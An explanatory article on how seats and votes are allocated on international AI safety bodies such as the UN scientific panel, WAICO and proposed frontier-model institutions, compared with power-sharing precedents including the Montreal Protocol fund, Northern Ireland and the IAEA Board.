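# Representation quotas for AI developers and countries on shared AI safety bodies

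## AI safety bodies and the ways their seats are filled

Governments and AI companies have begun to work through shared AI safety bodies, which are institutions where several states or companies jointly assess AI risks, test models or set safety standards. A United Nations panel of scientists writes a yearly assessment, and a network of government testing offices compares methods for testing new models. The European Union has its own expert bodies, China has launched a world organisation based in Shanghai, and the industry has its own associations and a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The founders of each body have to decide who gets a place, and in some cases the candidates far outnumber the places.

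One way to fill seats on an AI safety body is to guarantee them in its rules to particular countries, regions or AI developers. Supporters expect such guarantees to reduce distrust, because nobody then needs to fear that rivals will decide without them. Critics expect the guarantees to remain after the reasons for them have gone, making an unequal distribution of seats permanent.

The choice became pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of some twenty countries asked UN member states to explore a new international institution for the most advanced AI models. Whoever designs it will have to decide who sits on it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, Pax Silica, growing up alongside China's new organisation. It also reports an estimate from the UN panel that the United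 States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Allocating seats in proportion to computing power would therefore produce a very different council from giving every region equal seats.

A body's membership may also affect what it works on. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states held in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

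### The basic terms, on an invented council

Suppose a dozen countries set up a seven-member council to test new AI models before their release. They promise one seat to Country A, which builds most of the models, one to Country B, its main rival, and one to some country from the southern hemisphere. These three are *reserved seats*, which written rules guarantee to a named member or to a category. For the other four seats, the charter requires only "due regard to geographical balance". This is *norm-based allocation*, which follows custom or a general aim without fixed numbers. The four seats might go to four different continents one year, but three of them could go to Country A's neighbours in another year without clearly breaking a rule.

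A founder can also set a cap, such as "no more than two members from any country". A cap limits how many seats a country or developer can hold, but it doesn't guarantee them one.

Members also differ in whom they answer to. If Country B's member is a diplomat, she votes as her ministry tells her. If she serves in a *personal capacity*, she is an individual expert and takes no instructions from a government or employer. Country B then has a national on the council but does not control her vote. Disputes over whether a country "has a seat" are often about which of these arrangements counts.

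A member's share of the votes can also differ from its share of the seats. If A's member casts three votes and the six others cast one each, A's *voting weight*, the number of votes it casts, is three out of nine, although it has only one seat in seven. With a simple majority of five votes, A needs two partners to pass a decision, while a coalition without A needs five of the six other members.

A *veto* is the power of one member to block a decision. The founders can grant one explicitly, for instance by requiring Country B's consent to every decision, even though B has only one vote. They can also create one through the voting threshold. If a decision needs seven of the nine votes, A can block it with its three votes.

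### Three kinds of distrust

Advocates of reserved seats are usually responding to distrust between states. A government may fear that a rival will use a shared body to learn its secrets, slow its industry or write rules that favor the rival. The American delegate at the UN cited this fear in opposing the UN panel in February 2026. In remarks carried by the Inquirer, she said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". A reserved seat would address this fear only in part if its holder could be outvoted, though a veto might be enough.

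AI developers have reasons to distrust competitors on a shared safety body. Serious safety testing requires access to a model before its release, and a developer has good cause to deny that access to a competitor's employee. It may also suspect that a competitor on the board will vote to delay its product. Giving each developer a seat protects them all from decisions made without their knowledge, but it also brings rivals into a body that handles sensitive material.

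The public may distrust both governments and companies. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 at which policy specialists saw negative attitudes towards AI across Western publics. The participants thought the main concern was job losses, and they saw a widespread sense that nobody can stop the technology. A council that guarantees places to the two leading powers and the largest developers may not reassure people who feel that way, because it could look to them like an arrangement among the parties that need watching. A reserved seat can therefore lower one kind of distrust and raise another, so evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

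### The UN panel: balance criteria and a cap

Among AI safety bodies, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the fullest public record. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Their main task is to produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the Panel cannot set or enforce rules.

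The UN accepted applications through a public call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office then reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reports. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them.

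Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to choose the Panel's members on the basis of "outstanding expertise", an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He also had to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to people nominated by member states. None of these criteria is numerical, so the Panel is mostly a case of norm-based allocation. Two rules are stricter, in that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The resolution reserves places only for the co-chairs. The members must elect one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

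A June negotiating draft from the United Nations (2025) included the cap on nationality and the reference to states' nominations. The 17 July draft, also from the United Nations (2025), dropped both and kept only the cap on affiliation. The final text has all three. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* included the objection that the nationality cap could keep out world-class experts, which is a reasonable worry because so much of the field's talent works in so few countries.

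The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives the nationality of all 40. Sorted by the UN's regional groups, with the United States, Israel and Türkiye counted among the Western states, they come out as follows:

| UN regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

Every region got in without a quota. The United States, China and Germany each reached the limit of two.

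However, members' listed nationalities do not always match where they work. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, but only two are listed as Americans. The other six are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Italy and the Philippines. Of the eight African members, at least three work at universities outside Africa, in the United States, Switzerland and Canada. This weakens the objection about lost talent, since researchers at leading American institutions can join under another nationality. It also weakens any claim that the count by nationality measures whose working conditions and concerns the Panel reflects. Princeton and ETH Zurich have also reached the cap on affiliation, with two members each.

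Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each have an employee on the Panel, but these employees serve in a personal capacity, so none of the companies has a seat in the sense defined above. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term.

States created the Panel by consensus but voted on its membership. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list of members, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and, according to the Inquirer, criticised the way the UN had chosen the members as "nontransparent".

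Ukraine supported the Panel, but its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Members serve in a personal capacity, but this was evidently not enough to persuade Ukraine that he would act independently of Russia. China raised no such objection and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The British delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The request made sense because the resolution has no rule for what happens when the 40 members disagree.

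The American vote is only partial evidence that the UN should have offered Washington a reserved seat. A seat filled by the US government would have addressed the complaint about opaque selection, but not the complaint that AI is none of the UN's business. Including two Americans on the list did not win Washington's support. The Panel's independence from governments and companies also remains in dispute. After the Panel's first report, in July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published a critique in Tech Policy Press with a headline stating that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

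### Nominees, testing offices and European experts

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, has an advisory panel that reserves a seat for each participating government, which chooses the person who fills it. The UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists 33 seats, one for each of the 30 countries that Britain invited to its 2023 AI Safety Summit and one each for the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The United States nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, China a professor at its Academy of Sciences, and Japan a senior executive of Sony.

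The panel's weakness is that it guarantees seats only to countries on a British guest list from 2023, which left out Russia and others. Australia and the Philippines have guaranteed seats but had not named anyone to fill them when the notice was updated. The stakes are modest because the panel advises the chair on the report's content, and he is not bound by a vote.

A list of a body's members doesn't show which seats belong to countries. Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sits on the Safety Report's panel as India's nominee, but he serves on the UN Panel in a personal capacity.

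The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only African member. The founding statement contains no regional quota or voting rule. Members work through joint testing exercises and shared methods, so there has been little to vote on, and the most important decision is who can join. A regional quota would have little effect in such a network unless the countries it brought in also had the staff to run tests.

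The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for two advisory bodies, which separate expertise from representation more clearly than the UN does. The European Commission selects the experts on one of them, the scientific panel, for their technical knowledge and independence from any AI provider. The Commission must ensure "fair gender and geographical representation", and its later implementing rules allow for up to 60 members. The experts can alert the EU's AI Office when they suspect a general-purpose model poses a risk at European level.

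The advisory forum is the body that represents different interests. The Commission appoints its members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Five institutions have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. All five have a role in applying the law, and no AI developer has a permanent seat.

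### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty for an intergovernmental body. WAICO's aims include development and fairness as well as safety, so it is only partly a shared AI safety body.

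The signing settled who WAICO's founders are but did not make clear how they will decide anything. Xinhua's announcements give the organisation's purposes and headquarters, but no voting rule and no date for the agreement to enter into force. If each of the 29 signatories had one vote, any fifteen of the others could outvote China. If votes depended on financial contributions, or if an executive council had permanent members, China could control the organisation. Until the rules are public, WAICO can't serve as evidence for or against reserved seats.

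Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the launch and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise saw no Western participants and few African ones, and described the launch as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Several also feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together harden the division into two camps, although Kazakhstan belongs to both.

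The six bodies compare as follows:

| Body | Seats or members | Who appoints | Allocation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Balance criteria without numbers; at most two per nationality or affiliation; one co-chair each from a developed and a developing country |
| International AI Safety Report, advisory panel | 33 (two vacant in July 2025) | 30 governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU | One reserved seat for each |
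| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 10 at its founding | Each member sends its own institute or office | No quota or voting rule in the founding statement |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | Expertise and independence; fair gender and geographical representation |
| EU advisory forum | No number fixed in the AI Act | European Commission | Five permanent institutional seats; the rest balanced among interests |
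| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Each state joins by treaty | No voting rule in the launch announcements |

None of these bodies is known to have the power to stop a company from releasing a model. States may accept a loose rule for choosing who writes a report but refuse the same rule for a body that can inspect their laboratories.

### Two calls for something stronger

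The September statement describes a body of that second kind. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, and the text is available as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

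The first list of supporters had leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, but that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent. Support extended beyond Europe to Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Of the absent countries, the United States and China together have roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate.

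The statement does not specify who would sit on the new institution, how it would vote or whether companies would take part. It does call for countries across all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation", but a country could have that access without a seat. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency and leaves details such as the thresholds for governments to negotiate.

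On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video link. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository, strengthen warnings about serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The evaluation work is to build on the International Network, which would make membership of that network matter more than it has so far.

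Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that six states signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed the same document as the governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the Élysée's communiqué.

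ABC Color and Arab48 both describe the commitments in some detail, but neither mentions any rule about who would sit on the proposed mechanism. Companies are among the signatories, but that doesn't show whether they would be members of the mechanism, advisers to it or simply the firms whose models it examines.

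## The case for guaranteed seats for every region and for rival powers

Supporters of guaranteed seats want the charter of a stronger AI institution to reserve a seat for every region and for each of the powers that distrust each other most, currently the United States and China. They consider a general aim of "geographical balance" insufficient.

The theory behind guaranteed seats comes from the study of countries with deep religious, linguistic or ethnic divisions. A minority in such a country can lose every vote in parliament for decades, which gives it little reason to respect the results.

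### Lijphart's theory of power-sharing

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the theory by studying religious divisions in his native Netherlands. *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart, 1998) lists four features that power-sharing systems have in common. The right-hand column below adds a possible counterpart for AI, which is not part of his theory.

| Feature | In a divided country | On a shared AI safety body |
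|---|---|---|
| Joint executive | The government includes all the important rival groups | The United States and China both sit on the governing council |
| Proportionality | Groups receive representation and public posts in proportion to their size | Regions share out the council seats and the testers' jobs |
| Group autonomy | Each group runs its own affairs as far as possible | Each state tests its own developers' models and shares the results |
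| Mutual veto | A minority can block decisions on the most vital matters | A state can block inspections of its laboratories |

Proportionality is the hardest of these to apply to an AI council. A country can count its Catholics and Protestants, but a region's fair share of seats depends on whether one counts people, states or computing power. Giving every region the same number of seats isn't proportional by any of these measures, so supporters have to justify it on other grounds.

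Lijphart's main evidence for power sharing is that leaders repeatedly arrived at it independently. He lists eleven countries that adopted it, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, most of them during great tension or violence. Only the South Africans drew on an earlier example. The Colombian peacemakers of 1958, for instance, knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917. The economist Arthur Lewis reached similar proposals in 1965 by thinking about why democracy was breaking down in West Africa. Lijphart concludes that sharing power was the most rational choice for leaders facing civil strife.

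This shows that frightened rivals often choose power-sharing, but not that it lasts. The arrangement in Cyprus broke down after three years, Czechoslovakia split in two, and Lebanon had a civil war. In *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004), Lijphart still recommended a cabinet with prescribed power-sharing and argued that nothing else could accommodate the demands of deeply divided groups. Others disagree, including the school Horowitz (2014) calls centripetalist, which relies on electoral incentives for moderates to compromise. Statistical studies of power-sharing have had mixed results.

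### Why a fearful state might join

Guaranteed seats are meant to make cooperation less risky. In a hypothetical example, suppose country B is deciding whether to join a council that tests AI models before their release. B expects to gain 10 units from learning about dangers in foreign models. However, it fears that a majority might vote to pass B's own test results to its rivals, in which case it would lose 30 units. If B puts the chance of this at one in two, its expected loss is 15 units, which is more than it expects to gain, so it stays out.

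The other members could promise never to hold such a vote, but a majority that can pass the measure can also break the promise, and the governments that made it may be gone in a few years. B therefore has no good reason to believe the promise, even though everyone would be better off if it held. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

A reserved seat gives B more security than a promise, because its delegate sees proposals while they are still drafts and can object, suggest changes and look for partners. If this lowers B's estimate of the danger from one in two to one in five, the expected loss falls to 6 units and joining is worth 4. The break-even point is a chance of one in three. B can repeat the calculation every year, so lowering the danger also gives B less reason to leave or to hide its results. B's rivals benefit too, because once B submits its models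 for testing, they have less reason to fear that it is racing ahead in secret and can more easily accept delays to their own models.

A veto would protect B better than a seat alone, because B could block any release of its results and its expected loss would fall to zero. But the other members would want vetoes as well, and the council would agree less often. If the resulting deadlock destroyed half the benefit of membership, joining would be worth 5 units to B, slightly more than the 4 it gets from a seat without a veto. If deadlock destroyed more than 60% of the benefit, B would be better off if no member had a veto. That threshold would be lower for a member with a smaller expected loss.

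All of this assumes that B fears particular decisions. A state that rejects any international say over its AI industry gains little from a seat, and the United States objected to the UN panel partly on these grounds. A seat could even make things worse if the majority outvoted B's delegate month after month.

### How writers on AI make the case

Shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the research organisation GovAI published Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* on its blog, an early argument for broader participation. Adan concedes that rich countries have reasons to talk among themselves. Small groups of similar countries agree more quickly, and only a few countries build the leading systems. Agreements can also spread later, as an OECD plan for a minimum tax rate did when it grew to more than 130 countries.

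Adan answers that AI capabilities will spread as well. As development becomes cheaper, more states will be able to undermine an agreement, and for some dangers one state is enough. For example, if one country fails to stop the publication of AI tools that help people design biological weapons, every country is exposed. States that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and they can object to provisions that would otherwise keep them out later. Adan also warns that excluded countries might turn to a rival coalition, perhaps one led by China.

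Western exclusion may not have been the main reason China founded its own organisation in 2026, since China had its own reasons to lead one and few Africans came to the launch. Adan's historical examples are also weaker than they look. She suggests that two treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, faltered because they bred mistrust among the countries left out, but the decisive opposition came from within the group that had negotiated them. France pulled out of the first in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the second in 2012.

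Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute in June 2026, Ryan (2026) argues that such a coalition would struggle with both verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan would seat the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks "at the centre of setting testing and reporting standards". Many of these are developing countries with weak cyber defences and overstretched health systems.

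Ryan also notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons and left negotiations that had lasted a decade. Ryan takes this as a reason to start work on verification early. But the United States had taken a full part in those negotiations, so participation alone doesn't secure agreement.

The most-cited numbers on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. The report looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 were parties to none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None was in the Western group.

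Only the seven G7 members could have been parties to all seven initiatives, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count of 118 countries that were party to none is more informative, even though the sample leaves out UN agreements, which include far more states. The Advisory Body accepts that selective groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting, but argues that global representation matters more as governance matures.

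These works support inclusion but don't quite make a case for reserved seats. Adan wants invitations to discussions. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel of 30 to 50 people serving in their personal capacity, with regional diversity but no fixed shares. Only Ryan asks for seats for a category of states, and someone would still have to decide which states are most exposed. The commitment argument does support reserving seats, because a host can withdraw an invitation more easily than members can rewrite a charter.

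### A right to be heard and a reason to comply

Most of these writers combine two claims: that people deserve a voice in decisions that affect them, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped make. These claims need different evidence, and the Advisory Body discusses them separately, with one paragraph on equity and the next on effectiveness.

The claim about voice would hold even if inclusion changed nobody's behaviour. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) gives an idea of what the missing voices might add. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists risks to African values and to the environment, including electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies, as well as more familiar ones such as bias and unemployment. A council without African members might never discuss these environmental risks. A regional seat is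 a crude remedy, though, since one or two delegates would have to speak for 54 countries that don't all agree.

The claim about compliance is a prediction that evidence could refute. It also leads to a different list of members. A small island state may be badly exposed to cyberattacks, but it can't wreck an agreement on frontier models, so it has a strong claim to a voice but hardly any based on compliance. China's claim rests largely on what it could do if it stayed outside. A charter that guarantees seats to every region and to rival powers therefore needs both arguments, each with its own support.

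### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The best precedent for equal guaranteed seats comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set timetables for cutting the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first because they thought the industrial countries should pay the costs. Both used little of these chemicals at the time, but their demand was growing fast. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a British speaker's view that the controls could succeed only if every country signed. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

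In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries meet their obligations. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* divide the committee's 14 seats equally between developing and developed countries, and each group chooses its own members. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two seats each. The seventh developing-country seat rotates among these regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The two groups take turns chairing the committee.

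The committee tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, a form of *double majority*. When all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, but no single country can. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study from 1999, called the equal voting powers "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

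The committee seems to have worked. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, judged in 2019 that the Fund's structure had been effective and enduring. Countries with very different priorities had agreed on rules for supporting nearly 150 states, although the assessors also found delays and onerous reporting. They noted trusting relationships among the secretariat, the committee members and the agencies that run the projects, but attributed these to low staff turnover, so the seats may not explain the trust.

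Equal votes are also unlikely to have been the main reason China and India joined. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, finds that money and technology were the dominant factors, along with the threat of trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. The vote on how to spend the money made the deal easier to accept, particularly for India, which feared that rich countries would use environmental rules to control it. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also give the Fund a key role in China's decision to ratify, along with China's wish to appear responsible. The equal votes probably helped, but as part of a package with the money and technology.

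A shared AI safety body would need a package of its own. The Advisory Body cites estimates that building AI capacity in poorer countries would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, and proposes a global fund. Money would not remove the other differences between regulating AI and phasing out CFCs. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly, and consumers hardly noticed. The committee allocates grants, whereas an AI body might have to delay a valuable product or examine a laboratory that its owners consider a military secret.

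The Fund also does not guarantee any particular power a seat. The United States and China both sat on the committee in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund. But Ecolex's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025), which the parties adopted that November, names seven developing countries, including India and Brazil but not China. The Fund is therefore a much better precedent for regional seats than for permanent seats for rival powers.

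### Deadlock in Northern Ireland

Critics of power-sharing often point to Northern Ireland, where the 1998 peace agreement contains most of what Lijphart recommends. Members of the Assembly register as unionist (in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of a united Ireland) or other. Certain important decisions need a cross-community vote, which requires either an overall majority that includes a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% overall and at least 40% of each. Thirty members can also demand such a vote on other matters. In 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party used this power to block a motion for same-sex marriage that had won by 53 votes to 52, which went well beyond the vital interests the veto was meant to protect.

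The executive is even easier to stop. The First Minister and deputy First Minister hold office jointly, and if one resigns the other loses the post. Northern Ireland had no working executive from October 2002 to May 2007, from January 2017 to January 2020, and from February 2022 to February 2024. With a shorter suspension in 2000, these gaps add up to nearly ten of the first 24 years.

Defenders reply that power-sharing should be compared with majority rule, which Northern Ireland had tried. Unionists governed alone from 1921 to 1972, and the conflict that began late in that period killed about 3,500 people. None of the collapses after 1998 brought back violence on that scale, and each time the parties returned to the same institutions. Defenders also blame the longest breakdowns on disputes that no voting rule could have settled, such as paramilitary activity and the trade rules after Brexit.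 The rules can also change, and since 2022 a demand for a cross-community vote has needed support from more than one party.

Lijphart has a more general answer to the charge that shared government is slow. He found that consensus democracies managed growth, inflation, unemployment and public order about as well as majoritarian ones. But he compared stable democracies, many of which have coalition governments without formal vetoes for each group, so his findings answer complaints about slowness better than complaints about collapse. The comparison with majority rule in Northern Ireland is stronger evidence for power sharing, although ceasefires, police reform and cooperation between London and Dublin also helped to keep the peace.

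The harm from deadlock on an AI council would depend on whether developers need the council's approval to release a model. If they may release it unless the council objects, a deadlocked council can't stop them. If they need approval, deadlock blocks the release, and a government could use its veto to hold back a foreign competitor. In Belfast, civil servants continued existing policy while the politicians argued. A council for frontier models could not rely on existing policy for long, because tests that suited last year's models may miss dangers in newer ones.

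### States can leave

The communities of Northern Ireland have to go on living beside each other even when their leaders stop governing together. When power-sharing broke down, the British government could also pass laws and budgets for Northern Ireland and press the parties to return. States on an AI safety body would have no such authority above them. If the United States or China left, it would keep its own testers, developers and computing power, and would lose mainly access to other countries' results and influence over common rules.

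Guaranteed seats matter more to the body when members can leave, because it can't hold on to a member that feels cheated. But the option to leave also makes these seats less valuable to the strongest states, since a power that can wreck an agreement by leaving already has something close to a veto. A reserved seat improves a small country's position much more because it has no such power, but the agreement would survive that country's departure.

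The commitment argument works best for countries that could undermine an agreement by staying out but also want something from its members. China and India were in this position in 1990, when they could have ruined the ozone agreement but wanted foreign money, technology and trade. Today, countries with growing AI industries that still depend on foreign chips may be in a similar position, perhaps including India. The United States fits this description least, because it has most of the computing power and the least need for other countries' computing power.

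## The case for seats by capability, contribution or alliance

The United States gains less than any other country from a reserved seat with an equal vote, so some writers argue that the founders of a shared AI safety body have to offer the strongest countries seats or votes that reflect their strength. They argue that the body can bind only its members, so leading developers could ignore its standards if the countries that build and host frontier models stayed out. They also argue that those countries won't join a council where a majority of weaker states could outvote them on security.

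Older organisations offer some evidence for this. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that weighted votes make it easier to recruit powerful states, but leave weaker members more open to exploitation and tend to go with lower compliance. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls the survey rough and drew much of it from conversations with language models. Its main example is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. On this account, the United States stayed out because the Authority refused weighted votes in 1994. But the US government signed the 1994 agreement, which guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy. The Senate never approved it, so opposition at home may have mattered more than the voting rule.

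Powerful states have also accepted equal votes when they had little to lose. According to Forethought, Western powers joined the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade on those terms because it was mostly a forum for bargaining and was easy to leave. The argument for extra weight is therefore strongest for a body that could inspect laboratories or delay a model's release.

### Capability, contribution and alignment

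Strength can mean technical capability, the money or computing power that a country contributes, or its place in an alliance, and each would produce a different council. If seats were allocated by capability, the United States and China would come first. Allocating them by contribution could give a seat to a rich Gulf state that has built few leading models of its own, while allocating them by alliance would include New Zealand and leave out China.

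The criteria also serve different purposes. Founders use capability to bring in the countries whose models most need testing, and contribution to pay for the work. They use alliance to protect secrets, because allies already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. But choosing members by alliance is hard to reconcile with the argument for seating the most capable countries, since a council of American allies can't bind China. Anyone who proposes such a council has to explain how it would influence Chinese developers from outside, for example through trade.

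### The IAEA's Board of Governors

The nearest precedent for seats by capability is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Board has 35 members. The IAEA's Statute fills its seats as follows:

| Type of seat | Number | Who chooses | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
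| The countries most advanced in nuclear technology, anywhere in the world | 10 | Outgoing Board | One year, renewable |
| The most advanced country in each of eight areas that has none of those ten | 3 in practice | Outgoing Board | One year, renewable |
| Fixed numbers for seven areas, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East | 20 | General Conference of all members | Two years, with no immediate return |
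| Seats that several areas share | 2 | General Conference of all members | Two years |

Capability secures a country's seat, but each member has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so when all 35 members vote, the 13 designated members need at least five others to pass anything.

The regional rule lets in countries that are not among the world's leaders. On the first Board, in 1957, the five places for the most advanced countries went to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Brazil, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa qualified as the leaders of their regions. An AI council could copy this by reserving a place for the most capable country in Africa or Latin America.

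*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the IAEA's archives that the drafters argued bitterly over the designated seats. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. But the Statute never defined "most advanced", and later attempts to do so failed. A working group in 1988 compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor would be enough. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on the criteria for designation but could not agree on how much each should count.

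The outgoing Board therefore decides for itself which countries are most advanced, sometimes on political grounds. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear programme but also an apartheid government. Usually, though, it designates the same countries again. As early as 1969 the United States described the holders of the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members".

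According to South Africa's delegation, the drafters also agreed informally, without writing it into the Statute, that one of the three elected seats not tied to any area would go to Africa and the Middle East. Other governments denied that they were bound by any such agreement, and in 1957 the area's candidate, Morocco, lost the election. The South African delegation said this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust". In 1961 the General Conference adopted an amendment that guaranteed the area three elected seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country. While the amendment awaited ratification, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called second-class membership. The episode is good evidence for writing a regional guarantee into the rules.

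### The 1999 amendment

Enlarging the Board became much harder after that. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the IAEA's 109 member states but only 15% of the Board's seats, and a group of African and Asian countries asked for more. They were still asking in 1984, when the Board agreed to create a designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its seat that year, although the amendment providing for it did not enter into force until 1990.

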